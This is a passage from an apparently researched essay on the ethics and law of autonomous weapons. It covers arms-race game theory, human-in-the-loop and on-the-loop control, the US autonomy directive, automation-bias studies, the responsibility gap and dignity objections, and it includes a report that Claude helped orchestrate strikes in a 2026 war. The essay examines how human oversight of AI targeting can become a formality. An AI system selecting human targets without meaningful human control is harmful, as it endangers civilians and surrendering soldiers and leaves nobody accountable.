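Another argument is that the enemy will build robots that choose their own targets anyway, so a country that refuses to build them only puts itself at a disadvantage. Bondar and Mande write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. But earlier in the same paper they say that nobody has yet fielded true autonomy from start to finish, though Russia has come closest.

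Whether the argument works depends on what each side would do if it could trust the other. Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to field such robots or hold back. The table gives invented scores for two versions of this choice, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. A's score is listed first, and higher scores are better.

| Game and A's choice | B holds back | B fields robots |
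|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: A fields robots | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Assurance game: A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Assurance game: A fields robots | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains one point by fielding robots whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both field them and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by holding back. Inspections would not help without a penalty, because A would field robots even if it were certain that B had none. If inspectors would catch A half the time, the penalty would have to exceed two points to outweigh the one-point gain.

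In the assurance game, A does best to hold back if B holds back, but to field robots if B fields them. Having robots alone is worth less here, perhaps because B would soon copy them. If A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B will hold back, it expects 3.4 points from holding back and 2.8 from fielding robots. At 30 percent, it expects 1.9 from holding back and 2.3 from fielding robots. With these scores, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same, so reliable inspections could be enough to keep both sides from fielding robots.

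Some people would reject both sets of scores because they think everyone would be better off if both sides had robots. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defence minister for six months in 2026, said in The New York Times' *Enter the Killer Robots* that robots will eventually do all the fighting and that no people will be left in the strip along the front. If he is right, neither side has much reason to want a ban. But that would only hold if the machines stayed away from places where people live, and the Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026 was aimed at a petrol station in a city.

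Russia and Ukraine are both testing drones that choose their own targets. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports, citing Ukrainian officials, that Russia has tested them in Zaporizhzhia since May and that Ukraine is running its own tests in occupied Crimea. In both games the best reply to an enemy that fields robots is to field them too, so the tests do not show which game the two countries are playing. Each side can also blame the other. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates Ukraine's reported test of a "Terminator mode" to about mid-2024. If the report is true, a Russian official could cite that test to justify Russia's drones.

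It would be better evidence to see how a government acted when it had good reason to believe that its enemy was holding back. If it kept fielding robots, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma. If it stopped, or agreed to mutual weapons inspections, that would suggest an assurance game. It would also help to know how long the first country to field such robots keeps its advantage, because a lead of several years could decide a war, but a lead of a few weeks would be a poor reason to start a race. According to CSIS's study, enemies can copy drone hardware within weeks, but encryption makes software much harder to copy.

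Encryption would also make inspections harder. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Ukrainian officials said they could examine its code and see what kinds of targets it had been trained to recognise. Ukraine encrypts its own drone software, as would any country with secrets to protect or a violation to hide. An inspector with full access could tell whether a country was cheating, but might also learn how to defeat the weapon.

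The race for humanoids is at a much earlier stage. *Robot Soldiers Hit the Battlefield in Ukraine* (Barrientos, 2026) quotes Sankaet Pathak of Foundation, who sells humanoids to armed forces, as saying that a humanoid-soldier arms race "is already happening". But Baptista found no armed humanoid in an operational Chinese unit. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI-powered weapons should remain under human control. In August the Chinese military's newspaper urged researchers to move robotic "combatants" from laboratories to training grounds faster. The two Chinese statements are compatible if the robots are remotely controlled, but a cautious American planner would probably pay more attention to the newspaper.

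Even a real race does not require a country to copy everything its enemy builds. Bondar and Mande recommend that the United States experiment with autonomy in its own training exercises, which it could do without letting any robot choose people as targets in war. It could also build weapons that shoot only at drones and robots. An enemy's build-up does not justify attacking first, either. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer does not count the preparations of an ordinary arms race as a threat that justifies war, unless they break a limit that the countries have agreed on, formally or tacitly. An agreed limit on robots would therefore matter morally as well as strategically, since breaking it could count as such a threat.

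### Deterrence and escalation

Some advocates think large robot forces would prevent wars. According to NextGen Defense, Pathak told Forbes that if the US military could show it had 100,000 working robots, this would "end a lot of wars before they start". Fedorov has called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and said that countries that have them will be protected.

Robots could deter an invader by making an attack likely to fail. A small country could use them to guard a border too long for its soldiers to defend. This is plausible, but remotely controlled robots, mines and artillery could do much the same. The comparison with nuclear weapons is much weaker. A nuclear power can deter an enemy because it may be able to destroy the enemy's cities even after suffering an attack, which robot infantry cannot do. An enemy might also gamble on finding a way to jam the robots. Neighbouring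 countries might respond by building their own, since 100,000 robots guarding a border could also be used to invade.

NextGen Defense adds that experts think humanoids could make military action more likely, partly because leaders would go to war more readily if they risked fewer soldiers. Machines could also escalate a fight before anyone had decided to.

Suppose two countries each station 1,000 armed robots along their border, and each robot fires by mistake once in 10,000 days on average. A mistaken shot would occur about every five days. Most of these incidents might end with one damaged robot if operators had to approve any return fire. But if the robots returned fire automatically, dozens might be shooting before either commander knew which side had fired first.

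On the other hand, a government can forgive the loss of a robot more easily than the death of a soldier, so each incident might matter less. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, because no two countries have yet faced each other in peacetime with large robot armies. Russia invaded Ukraine before either side had ground robots in large numbers, so that war provides evidence about how robots affect fighting but little about whether they prevent it.

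### After the emergency

A government that lifts a constraint because of an emergency must restore it when the emergency ends or find another reason to leave it lifted. Walzer thought that the justification for bombing German cities, his own example, lapsed once Britain no longer faced defeat. The jamming argument also lapses wherever a link works reliably again. The arms-race argument can last much longer, because the enemy may keep its robots after a ceasefire. A government that armed its robots in an emergency could therefore cite the enemy's robots as a reason to keep them armed afterward.

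When a government says an emergency requires it to lift a constraint, people should ask whether it has promised to restore the constraint afterwards. Ukraine has repeatedly said that any decision to strike must remain in human hands, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*. That commits the government to keeping the constraint during the war, but does not settle what would happen if it lifted the constraint. Ukrainian law offers little further protection. Bondar told Nover in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* (2025) that Ukraine had no law limiting autonomous weapons, only a white paper that aimed not to restrict military AI.

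Fedorov had just lost his job and no longer spoke for the government when he told Kramer in July 2026 that Ukraine's shift towards robots and drones was too far along to reverse. He was talking about military planning and procurement as a whole, most of which involves remotely controlled machines. But if the shift is irreversible, it is hard to defend as an emergency measure.

In the United States, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires the Pentagon to review its directive on autonomous weapons every year. Bondar and Mande explain that the review is meant to keep up with AI's capabilities. It could tighten the rules, but it isn't tied to the end of a war. An expiry date in the order that lifts the constraint would be a clearer promise, because the government would have to justify each extension.

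## Human control of the decision to kill, and responsibility for it

Many people who want to arm robots say a person must still decide when a robot kills. Foundation promises this for its Phantom, and the Ukrainian and American governments make similar promises about their own weapons. This condition would preserve much of the harm-prevention constraint, since a person would still choose whom the robot shoots. But a person can approve an attack without really deciding, and if the robot then kills the wrong person, it may be unclear who should be held responsible for the death.

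### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's role by its relation to a loop, the repeated cycle of finding, selecting and attacking targets. With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until somebody approves the attack. This includes remotely controlled weapons and systems in which software proposes targets and a person confirms them. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it. With people out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active.

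The difference between having a person in the loop and on the loop matters most when the person does nothing. If the person falls asleep, a robot with an operator in the loop will not fire, because it needs the operator's approval, but a robot with a supervisor on the loop will keep firing, because it only stops if the supervisor intervenes.

The US military is considering a move from having a person in the loop to having a person on the loop. It revised its internal manual on choosing targets in April 2026, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter about the future. The chapter says that a person in the loop currently initiates actions, and it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

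A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the manual because the official was describing current practice. But "critical operational decisions" is vague. A commander who orders ten robots to hold a road has made a critical decision, even if software then selects every person they shoot.

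### What makes control meaningful

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase stands for the demand that a person understand each use of force and be able to direct and stop it. Pressing a button whenever a light comes on does not meet that demand.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the most influential account of what does, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of free will on which people control their actions if the process that leads to them responds to reasons and is their own. For machines, this becomes two conditions:

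1. **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a reason not to fire appears, such as a pair of raised hands, it holds fire.
2. **Tracing.** An investigator can trace what the system did to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person understands what the system can do, and also understands that others may rightly blame them for its effects.

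Neither condition requires anyone to press a button. For example, a warship's gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea may meet both while the captain only watches, because there are few reasons to hold fire and the captain knows how the gun behaves. Even when an operator approves each target, both conditions may go unmet if the operator has only a blurred picture to judge from.

This is a better test than counting the people in the loop, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can list every reason that might count against shooting someone, so a government could claim that almost any weapon tracks the relevant ones. The account also needs the word "moral", because a robot that perfectly carried out a commander's wish to kill prisoners would be under his control in the ordinary sense, but that control would not protect the prisoners.

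Tracing is difficult if nobody understands the software. Wood and Rebera (2026) explain in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that large systems trained on data are opaque even to their developers, who cannot see how a given input leads to an output. They think people with good judgement can still use such systems responsibly if they know enough about how the systems work. This seems right up to a point. A dog handler cannot explain the workings of the dog's brain, but has watched the dog in hundreds of situations. An army could get to know a robot in the same way, but that knowledge would become less reliable if an update changed the robot's behaviour.

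### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". At the UN talks in 2018, the US government said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgement over how, when and where to use a weapon without controlling each shot.

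Some of the directive's rules resemble tracking and tracing. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get an operator's input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the technology. But no rule requires a person to approve each target. In 2023 Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the update, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

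Most of the directive's force comes from a procedure called senior review. An autonomous weapon that needs it must pass twice:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it.
2. Before the armed forces field it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

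The same applies when someone turns an existing weapon into an autonomous one, or substantially changes the software, mission, surroundings or targets of an approved weapon. An update that let a remotely controlled gun robot pick its own human targets would therefore need six signatures. The directive does not cover an unarmed supply robot until someone arms it.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

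- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at objects;
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

So a ground robot may shoot down an approaching drone without senior review, as long as a person supervises it. None of the exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that selects people to kill. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, though not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need, so a wartime government could authorise such a weapon without repealing any rule.

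Outsiders know little about how strict the reviewers are. Under the 2012 version, a weapon had to meet 11 extra requirements. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said that no Pentagon organisation had tried to meet them, and took this as perhaps the best proof that the procedure was rigorous. But the armed forces may just have bought exempt weapons. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that by March 2019 no weapon had been required to undergo the review. In August 2023 an official said the process had started but the details were classified.

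It is also unclear which version of the directive is now in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September. As of December 2026, no new version appears to be public. The 2023 version may still apply, or the Pentagon may have replaced it without publishing the new one.

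The memorandum suggests what the new version might contain. Under it, commanders remain accountable and AI must be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor a system's actions and their results, and correct the system where necessary. A supervisor on the loop could meet that definition, but so could an officer who read a report the next morning and switched the robot off, even if it had already killed people during the night.

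Officials do not always describe the directive accurately. One told NOTUS in June 2026, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive also sets out how to get approval for weapons with no operator in the loop. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

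Bondar and Mande of CSIS want the definition to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drone or missile that strikes. This would close a loophole. If a program lists the targets and a soldier fires at each one in turn, every gun used is semi-autonomous, even though the program selected the targets.

Congress may write part of the standard into law. According to NOTUS, a Senate defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not specify what that judgement would involve. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, said Congress could make a difference by requiring a human to make the decision to use force.

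Rules also need staff to apply them, and a supervisor can correct a weapon only if someone is monitoring it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten posts. The survey covers ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage and not all of them weapons, so it cannot show how common these problems are.

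### Whether supervisors really decide

Wood and Rebera describe how keeping a person in the loop should work. Threat-detection software used by security staff flags an unarmed man. A staff member checks the video and sees that he has no weapon, so nothing happens to him. If the same software controlled a gun, it might have killed him.

Human control fails as a check if the person lacks the time to intervene, does not understand the system, cannot watch everything it does, or trusts it too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

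Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated this bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that reported events and recommended responses. The computer was very reliable, but when it failed to report an event, the students who had its help responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. Students with the computer also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and their other instruments, which were always right.

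Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to a decision to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments, more than 500 people saw brief images of possible targets, judged whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's randomly chosen opinion. When the robot disagreed, people usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell substantially.

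Some of this deference was reasonable. Suppose a person and a robot are each right 70 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the person loses no accuracy by switching to the robot's answer. But if the robot is guessing, it will disagree half the time, and the accuracy of a person who switches in 60 percent of those cases will fall from 70 to 58 percent. An operator cannot tell from a single recommendation whether the robot is as accurate as they are or just guessing.

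People may still trust a robot after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people during a staged fire alarm. All 26 followed it, though half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

People can also distrust AI. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of advice. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. Training might therefore help if it goes beyond a short introduction.

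None of these participants was a soldier with a real weapon. A soldier would take the decision more seriously, but would also be more tired and under more pressure. The experiments show that people often defer to machines, but they don't measure how often a trained gun-robot operator would do so.

In the 2026 US war against Iran, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, according to NOTUS. An average of one attack every 86 seconds might leave a single team too little time to think, but 20 teams approving targets in parallel would each have had almost half an hour per attack. Nobody can tell from the pace whether people really made the decisions without knowing how many of them checked the targets and what they looked at.

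Early in that war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that military data, reportedly out of date, listed as a military facility. NDTV reported that a strike on a school in the city of Minab, apparently the same one, killed an estimated 120 children. It is not publicly known whether AI proposed the target. But the mistake shows that a person's approval adds little if they check the proposal against the same bad data. A useful check needs a separate source, such as a recent photograph.

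An army could test whether its operators are really making the decision to kill. It could slip a few false targets into training exercises, such as a farmer with a spade, and count how often operators refuse to fire. It could repeat the test at the end of a long shift, since Wood and Rebera argue that judgement is a limited resource. If operators approved nearly all the false targets, the army would know that human approval was a formality.

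### The responsibility gap

A soldier who murders a prisoner can stand trial, but if a machine selected the victim, there might be nobody a court could fairly convict. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem a responsibility gap in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. People are normally responsible only for what they can foresee and control. The more a machine learns after it leaves the factory, the less its maker and user can foresee what it will do, so blaming either may be unfair.

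Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. In his view, a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for wrongful deaths in it. He then ruled out each candidate for that responsibility.

If the programmer warned buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the people who used it anyway took the risk. If the machine is autonomous, it may also do things that its programmer did not intend and could not have predicted. Sparrow compared the programmer to a parent, who is not to blame for everything a grown-up child does.

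The commander ordered the mission but not the attack on the column. Sparrow thought that if the machine chooses its own targets, holding the commander responsible for its choice is as unfair as punishing someone for a stranger's crime.

The machine cannot take the blame either, because punishment is pointless for something that cannot suffer. Fenoglio (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that to be responsible is to have a place among people who can challenge one another, demand reasons and impose penalties. A machine has no such place, however capable it is, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that a chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

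Having ruled out all three, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. The conclusion follows from his premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. The claim about the machine is hard to deny for any robot that exists now, but the claim about the commander is the weakest of the three.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that in civil law, a person is liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if nobody could have foreseen exactly how it would happen. A company that knows its software sometimes does unauthorised things has accepted that risk, and cannot use the software's unpredictability as an excuse. By the same reasoning, a commander who releases a robot that he knows sometimes shoots the wrong people has accepted the risk of those deaths.

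Criminal liability is harder to establish than civil liability because it usually requires that the defendant intended the harm, knew it would happen or at least consciously took an unreasonable risk. A commander who owed compensation might still be innocent of any crime. The responsibility gap Sparrow describes is therefore small if responsibility means owing compensation, but larger if it means deserving prison.

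### Ways of closing the gap

Military law already holds commanders responsible for crimes they did not order. Under Additional Protocol I, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew it was going to happen, or should have concluded so from the information they had, and did not do what they could to prevent it. This doctrine, called command responsibility, doesn't fit robots exactly, because a robot is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. But a legislature could apply the same standard to weapons, so that an officer who ignored reports of a robot shooting prisoners would be liable for later shootings. The officer would not be liable under this rule for a first shooting that no earlier report had warned of.

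States can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. The Protocol makes a warring party responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The soldiers who activate a robot are members of those forces, so their government cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. But a victim's family may find it very hard to make a foreign government pay. A large state might also treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war, since no official would lose anything.

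Someone could accept liability before the robot goes out. Arkin's ethical governor allows an attack only if a person has taken responsibility for it. This ensures that someone is named as responsible, but that person may be a junior soldier who had no real power to refuse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Accepting liability in advance seems fair only if the person has seen the test results, can cancel the mission and is senior enough to do so without ruining their career.

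Some people argue that the problem is that too many people share responsibility. A robot's makers, testers, reviewers, buyers, commanders and operators all contribute to what it does. Each can truthfully say that others did more, and a court may find that no single contribution was bad enough to convict anyone. Large organisations have long had this problem, and a government can reduce it by assigning duties beforehand. It could make one named official responsible for the tests, another for the decision to send the robot to a particular place and a third for watching it there.

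Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to such concerns about accountability. The signatures the directive requires would at least show who approved a weapon, although the public may never see them. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official is right about the software, but this statement does not identify which person in the chain would stand trial.

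### A soldier who surrenders to a robot

Suppose a robot with a machine gun guards a track near the front. An enemy soldier climbs out of a dugout, drops his rifle and raises his hands, and the robot shoots him dead. The law protects anyone who surrenders, and Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack a person knowing that he is out of the fight. Responsibility for the death depends on how the robot worked and what people did before it fired.

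When a robot is under remote control, the operator is the first person responsible. If he saw the man's raised hands and fired, he committed a war crime, just as if he had been holding the rifle. If his commander had told him to shoot everyone who came out, the commander is guilty too. If the video froze for two seconds and the operator honestly believed that the man was still armed, he may not be guilty of a crime. That would be a tragic mistake, but it would not leave a responsibility gap, because a person made the choice and a court can judge whether it was reasonable.

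Now suppose the robot selects targets itself and gives a supervisor five seconds to stop each attack. The supervisor watches six robots, each on its own screen. If he divides his attention evenly, five times out of six he will be looking at another screen when the countdown starts, and he may not see the man's raised hands before the robot kills him.

It would be unfair to put most of the blame on him, because the officer who gave one person six robots and the officials who approved a five-second countdown made it likely that he would miss something. But if he had been watching the right screen and had let the countdown run out because he hated the enemy, he would be as guilty as the remote operator who fired.

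Under full autonomy, an officer activates the robot in the evening and nobody watches it. There are several possibilities:

- The officer knew that the robot could not recognise surrender and sent it where soldiers were likely to give up. He answers for the death, and a prosecutor could argue that he knew what would happen.
- The manufacturer hid tests in which the robot had shot people with raised hands. Its managers answer, and the officer may be innocent.
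- The reviewers never asked for such tests. They were negligent, although few legal systems would treat them as war criminals.
- Everyone was careful. The robot recognised 99 of 100 surrenders in realistic tests, and this was one that it missed.

Only the last case is the kind that Matthias and Sparrow had in mind, and even there officials made a relevant choice when they accepted a 99 percent success rate. They could have worked out that if 300 soldiers surrendered to such robots, the robots would kill about three of them by mistake. They did not know which three, but a general who orders a bombardment doesn't know exactly whom it will kill either.

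The officials would still find it hard to justify the choice. Proportionality allows an attacker to cause some civilian deaths for a large enough military gain, but no similar rule allows the deaths of soldiers who have surrendered. The officials would have to show that the three deaths were unavoidable mistakes, which would be hard if remote control was available and would have prevented them. So they should answer for the deaths politically, and their state should pay compensation, even if no court could convict any of them.

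The dead man's family could then learn who had accepted the risk, but nobody had decided to kill him. Some philosophers think that killing him without such a decision violates his dignity, however careful everyone was.

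## Whether it is wrong in itself for a machine to kill

Many people would object to letting a robot choose whom to kill even if it recognised every surrender and an officer were answerable for each of its shots, because they think it is wrong in itself for a machine to make that choice. Better engineering cannot meet this objection, so anyone who wants to lift the harm-prevention constraint from such robots needs another answer to it.

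### The parity argument

One answer is that a robot is just another weapon:

1. A soldier may kill an enemy combatant in war.
2. A soldier may use a tool to do it.
3. An autonomous robot is a tool.
4. So a soldier may use an autonomous robot to kill an enemy combatant.

The first premise matches the law of war. A pacifist would reject it, but for reasons that also rule out rifles. Paul Kahn's doubts about killing without facing danger apply just as much to remote-controlled weapons, so they are not specific to autonomous robots.

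The second premise is too broad. A soldier may not use poison gas even on someone he could lawfully shoot. The premise is true only of tools that are not themselves forbidden or wrong, and opponents think autonomous robots are wrong. The argument therefore can't settle the dispute by itself, but opponents must still answer it by explaining what makes a robot different from a rifle.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Christof Heyns (2017), a South African lawyer and former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, points out that people who activate an autonomous weapon remain involved only in the wider decision. A bullet goes roughly where the soldier aims it, but a robot searching a village may shoot someone the soldier has never seen. In that respect, using the robot is more like sending another soldier. But unlike a soldier, a robot cannot understand the order, object to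 it or deserve blame.

Robert Sparrow, who developed the argument about the responsibility gap, takes the tool view seriously in *Robots and respect* (2016). An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who is there, and when a soldier lays a mine, nobody has yet determined whom it will kill. If missiles and mines are tools, it is hard to deny that a robot is one too. But Sparrow also notes that the more advocates praise a robot's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that it only carries out its user's intention.

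Whether a robot is a tool seems to depend on how much its user has decided beforehand. An officer who sends one to destroy tanks in an otherwise empty valley has already made almost all the morally important decisions. If he sends it to clear a town of fighters, he leaves most of those decisions to the software, and the third premise is much less convincing.

### The dignity objection

Heyns took the objection to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. According to JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013), he argued that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they "lack morality and mortality". UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* reported his view that taking any human life deserves at least some deliberation.

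In *Human rights, automation, and the dehumanization of lethal decision-making* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that individuals and states have a duty, in peace and in war, not to delegate to a machine the authority or capability to start using lethal force independently. According to Symons in *Banning killer robots*, Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch, argues that algorithms would reduce people to objects by translating human lives into numbers.

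The objection is that killing a person is permissible only if someone has considered whether to take that life, which requires some grasp of what a life is and what it means to lose one. A machine has no such grasp, so on this argument it is wrong to leave the decision to one.

Few people would dispute the claim about machines, at least for today's. The first step is harder to defend, because soldiers often kill without considering anyone's life. A gun crew shelling a trench knows nothing about the men in it, and a soldier who meets an enemy in a doorway may fire before he can think. Killing someone with a shell or a mine is no more respectful than killing them with a robot. Amanda Sharkey (2018) accepts that other weapons also compromise human dignity, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. Campaigners seem to have taken similar advice. A joint statement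 published by Human Rights Watch (2026) in November lists unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and weaker accountability, and mentions dignity only in its last sentence.

Heyns could reply that somebody did decide to shell that particular trench, and that mines are wrong for the same reason as robots. Sparrow notes that the comparison may make people more uneasy about mines instead of less uneasy about robots.

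Another reply concerns mercy. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* points out that people can choose not to kill even when killing is permissible. A soldier who comes across an enemy bathing may let him live, while a robot ordered to attack enemy soldiers would shoot him. Something valuable is lost, but an enemy combatant has no right to such mercy. A robot without compassion also has no desire for revenge.

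The objection is stronger outside war. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) notes that Heyns was writing about law enforcement when he made his most forceful claim, that killing by such machines is an "affront to human dignity". A police officer may shoot somebody only because of what that person is doing, so someone has to judge the person's conduct. In war, a soldier may shoot enemy soldiers because they belong to the enemy's army, even if they are asleep. Since this rule already disregards individual conduct, the objection to a machine applying it has less force.

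### Respect between enemies

Sparrow explains the difference between a robot and a shell in terms of how enemies should treat each other. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at them as a subject. On this view, even enemies trying to kill each other are in a relationship between persons, and the ban on attacking civilians is part of that relationship.

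If the robot is an agent that makes its own choices, this relationship is missing, because no person decides whether the victim lives or dies. If the robot is a tool, the relationship exists between the victim and the officer who launched it. Sparrow argues that the officer treats the enemy with contempt. He thinks most people would regard exposing someone to death by robot as treating them like vermin.

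What an act expresses depends partly on convention. Soldiers may kill an enemy with weapons that leave him burned or mangled, but they may not mutilate his corpse, although he can no longer feel anything. Mutilation is wrong because it expresses contempt. Similarly, Sparrow could condemn an attack by a robot but not one by an aircraft, even if both fired identical missiles and caused identical wounds, because he regards the officer's weapon as the whole robot, including the software that picks the target.

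This answers the comparison with shells, but Sparrow concedes that an objection based on convention is much weaker than critics of these weapons might like. People once thought snipers and submarines dishonourable, and few do now. If armies used robots for 30 years, soldiers might see nothing contemptuous in them either. But conventions can also become stricter, and Sparrow can point to chemical weapons, which many people once thought legitimate and most now think evil.

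People's feelings about contempt also may not depend on who chose the target. They may find it just as degrading to be killed by a remotely controlled robot as by one that picks its own targets. And using a robot that gives the enemy a chance to surrender before it fires might be more respectful than an artillery barrage.

### Two attacks with the same deaths

In each of two hypothetical attacks on a bunker, the same type of armed robot kills four enemy soldiers, and no civilians are nearby. In the first, an operator sees the bunker on a screen, chooses it and gives the command to fire. In the second, an officer sent the robot into a valley that morning to attack enemy positions, and its software chooses the bunker.

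*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) attributes the horror of autonomous weapons to three things: a machine with its own ideas of whom to harm, a decision in which no human has a role, and a machine that knows too little to be accurate. The third does not apply here, because the second robot hit the right target.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, find no moral difference between the two attacks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), some of them think restricting autonomous weapons would be ethically problematic if the weapons killed fewer innocent people. A consequentialist could still oppose the general use of such weapons because it might lead to more wars, but that would not make the machine's attack worse than the other.

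Deontologists think that some acts are wrong whatever their results. In the version of this view in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, taking a life requires human moral agency, so the second attack is wrong even though it killed the same people. But a deontologist has to explain why the officer's decision that morning does not count, since he decided to kill enemy soldiers in the valley, even though he did not choose these four.

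Someone who thinks about the victims' rights might say that neither attack wronged the four men, since they were combatants who had not surrendered. The officer may still have acted wrongly by activating the robot when he could not be sure that it would find only soldiers, and the good outcome was partly luck. This is a plausible account of what is wrong with many autonomous attacks, but the objection depends on how likely the robot is to find anyone else, and it would be much weaker in a valley where only soldiers could be.

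Another difference may be what killing does to the people who order it. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise those who kill as well as those who die, and that routine and official authorisation erode moral restraint. The operator has to look at the bunker before destroying it, while the officer may only read a number in the evening, and after a hundred such evenings he may care less about what it means. This psychological claim could be true, but somebody would have to test it.

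If the operator's attack would also kill a child whom the robot's software would have noticed, a consequentialist would prefer the autonomous attack. A strict deontologist would still prefer the operator's, which is hard to accept. Sparrow answers that killing fewer civilians than others do is the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently killed two civilians for every ten combatants could not excuse himself by saying that other soldiers killed three. Sparrow is right about the soldier's guilt, but a commander choosing between two weapons has good reason to choose the one that kills fewer children.

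The child's family would probably choose the robot too. Sparrow thinks such consent counts for little, because the attacker has left them to choose between two dangers they should not have to face. But a commander who is going to fight anyway can still learn from a forced choice which danger they fear more. Having a person choose the target therefore seems to matter somewhat in itself, but not enough to justify many extra deaths. Nobody has yet shown that an autonomous robot would prevent such deaths when a remotely controlled one could not.

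### The Catholic theologians' brief

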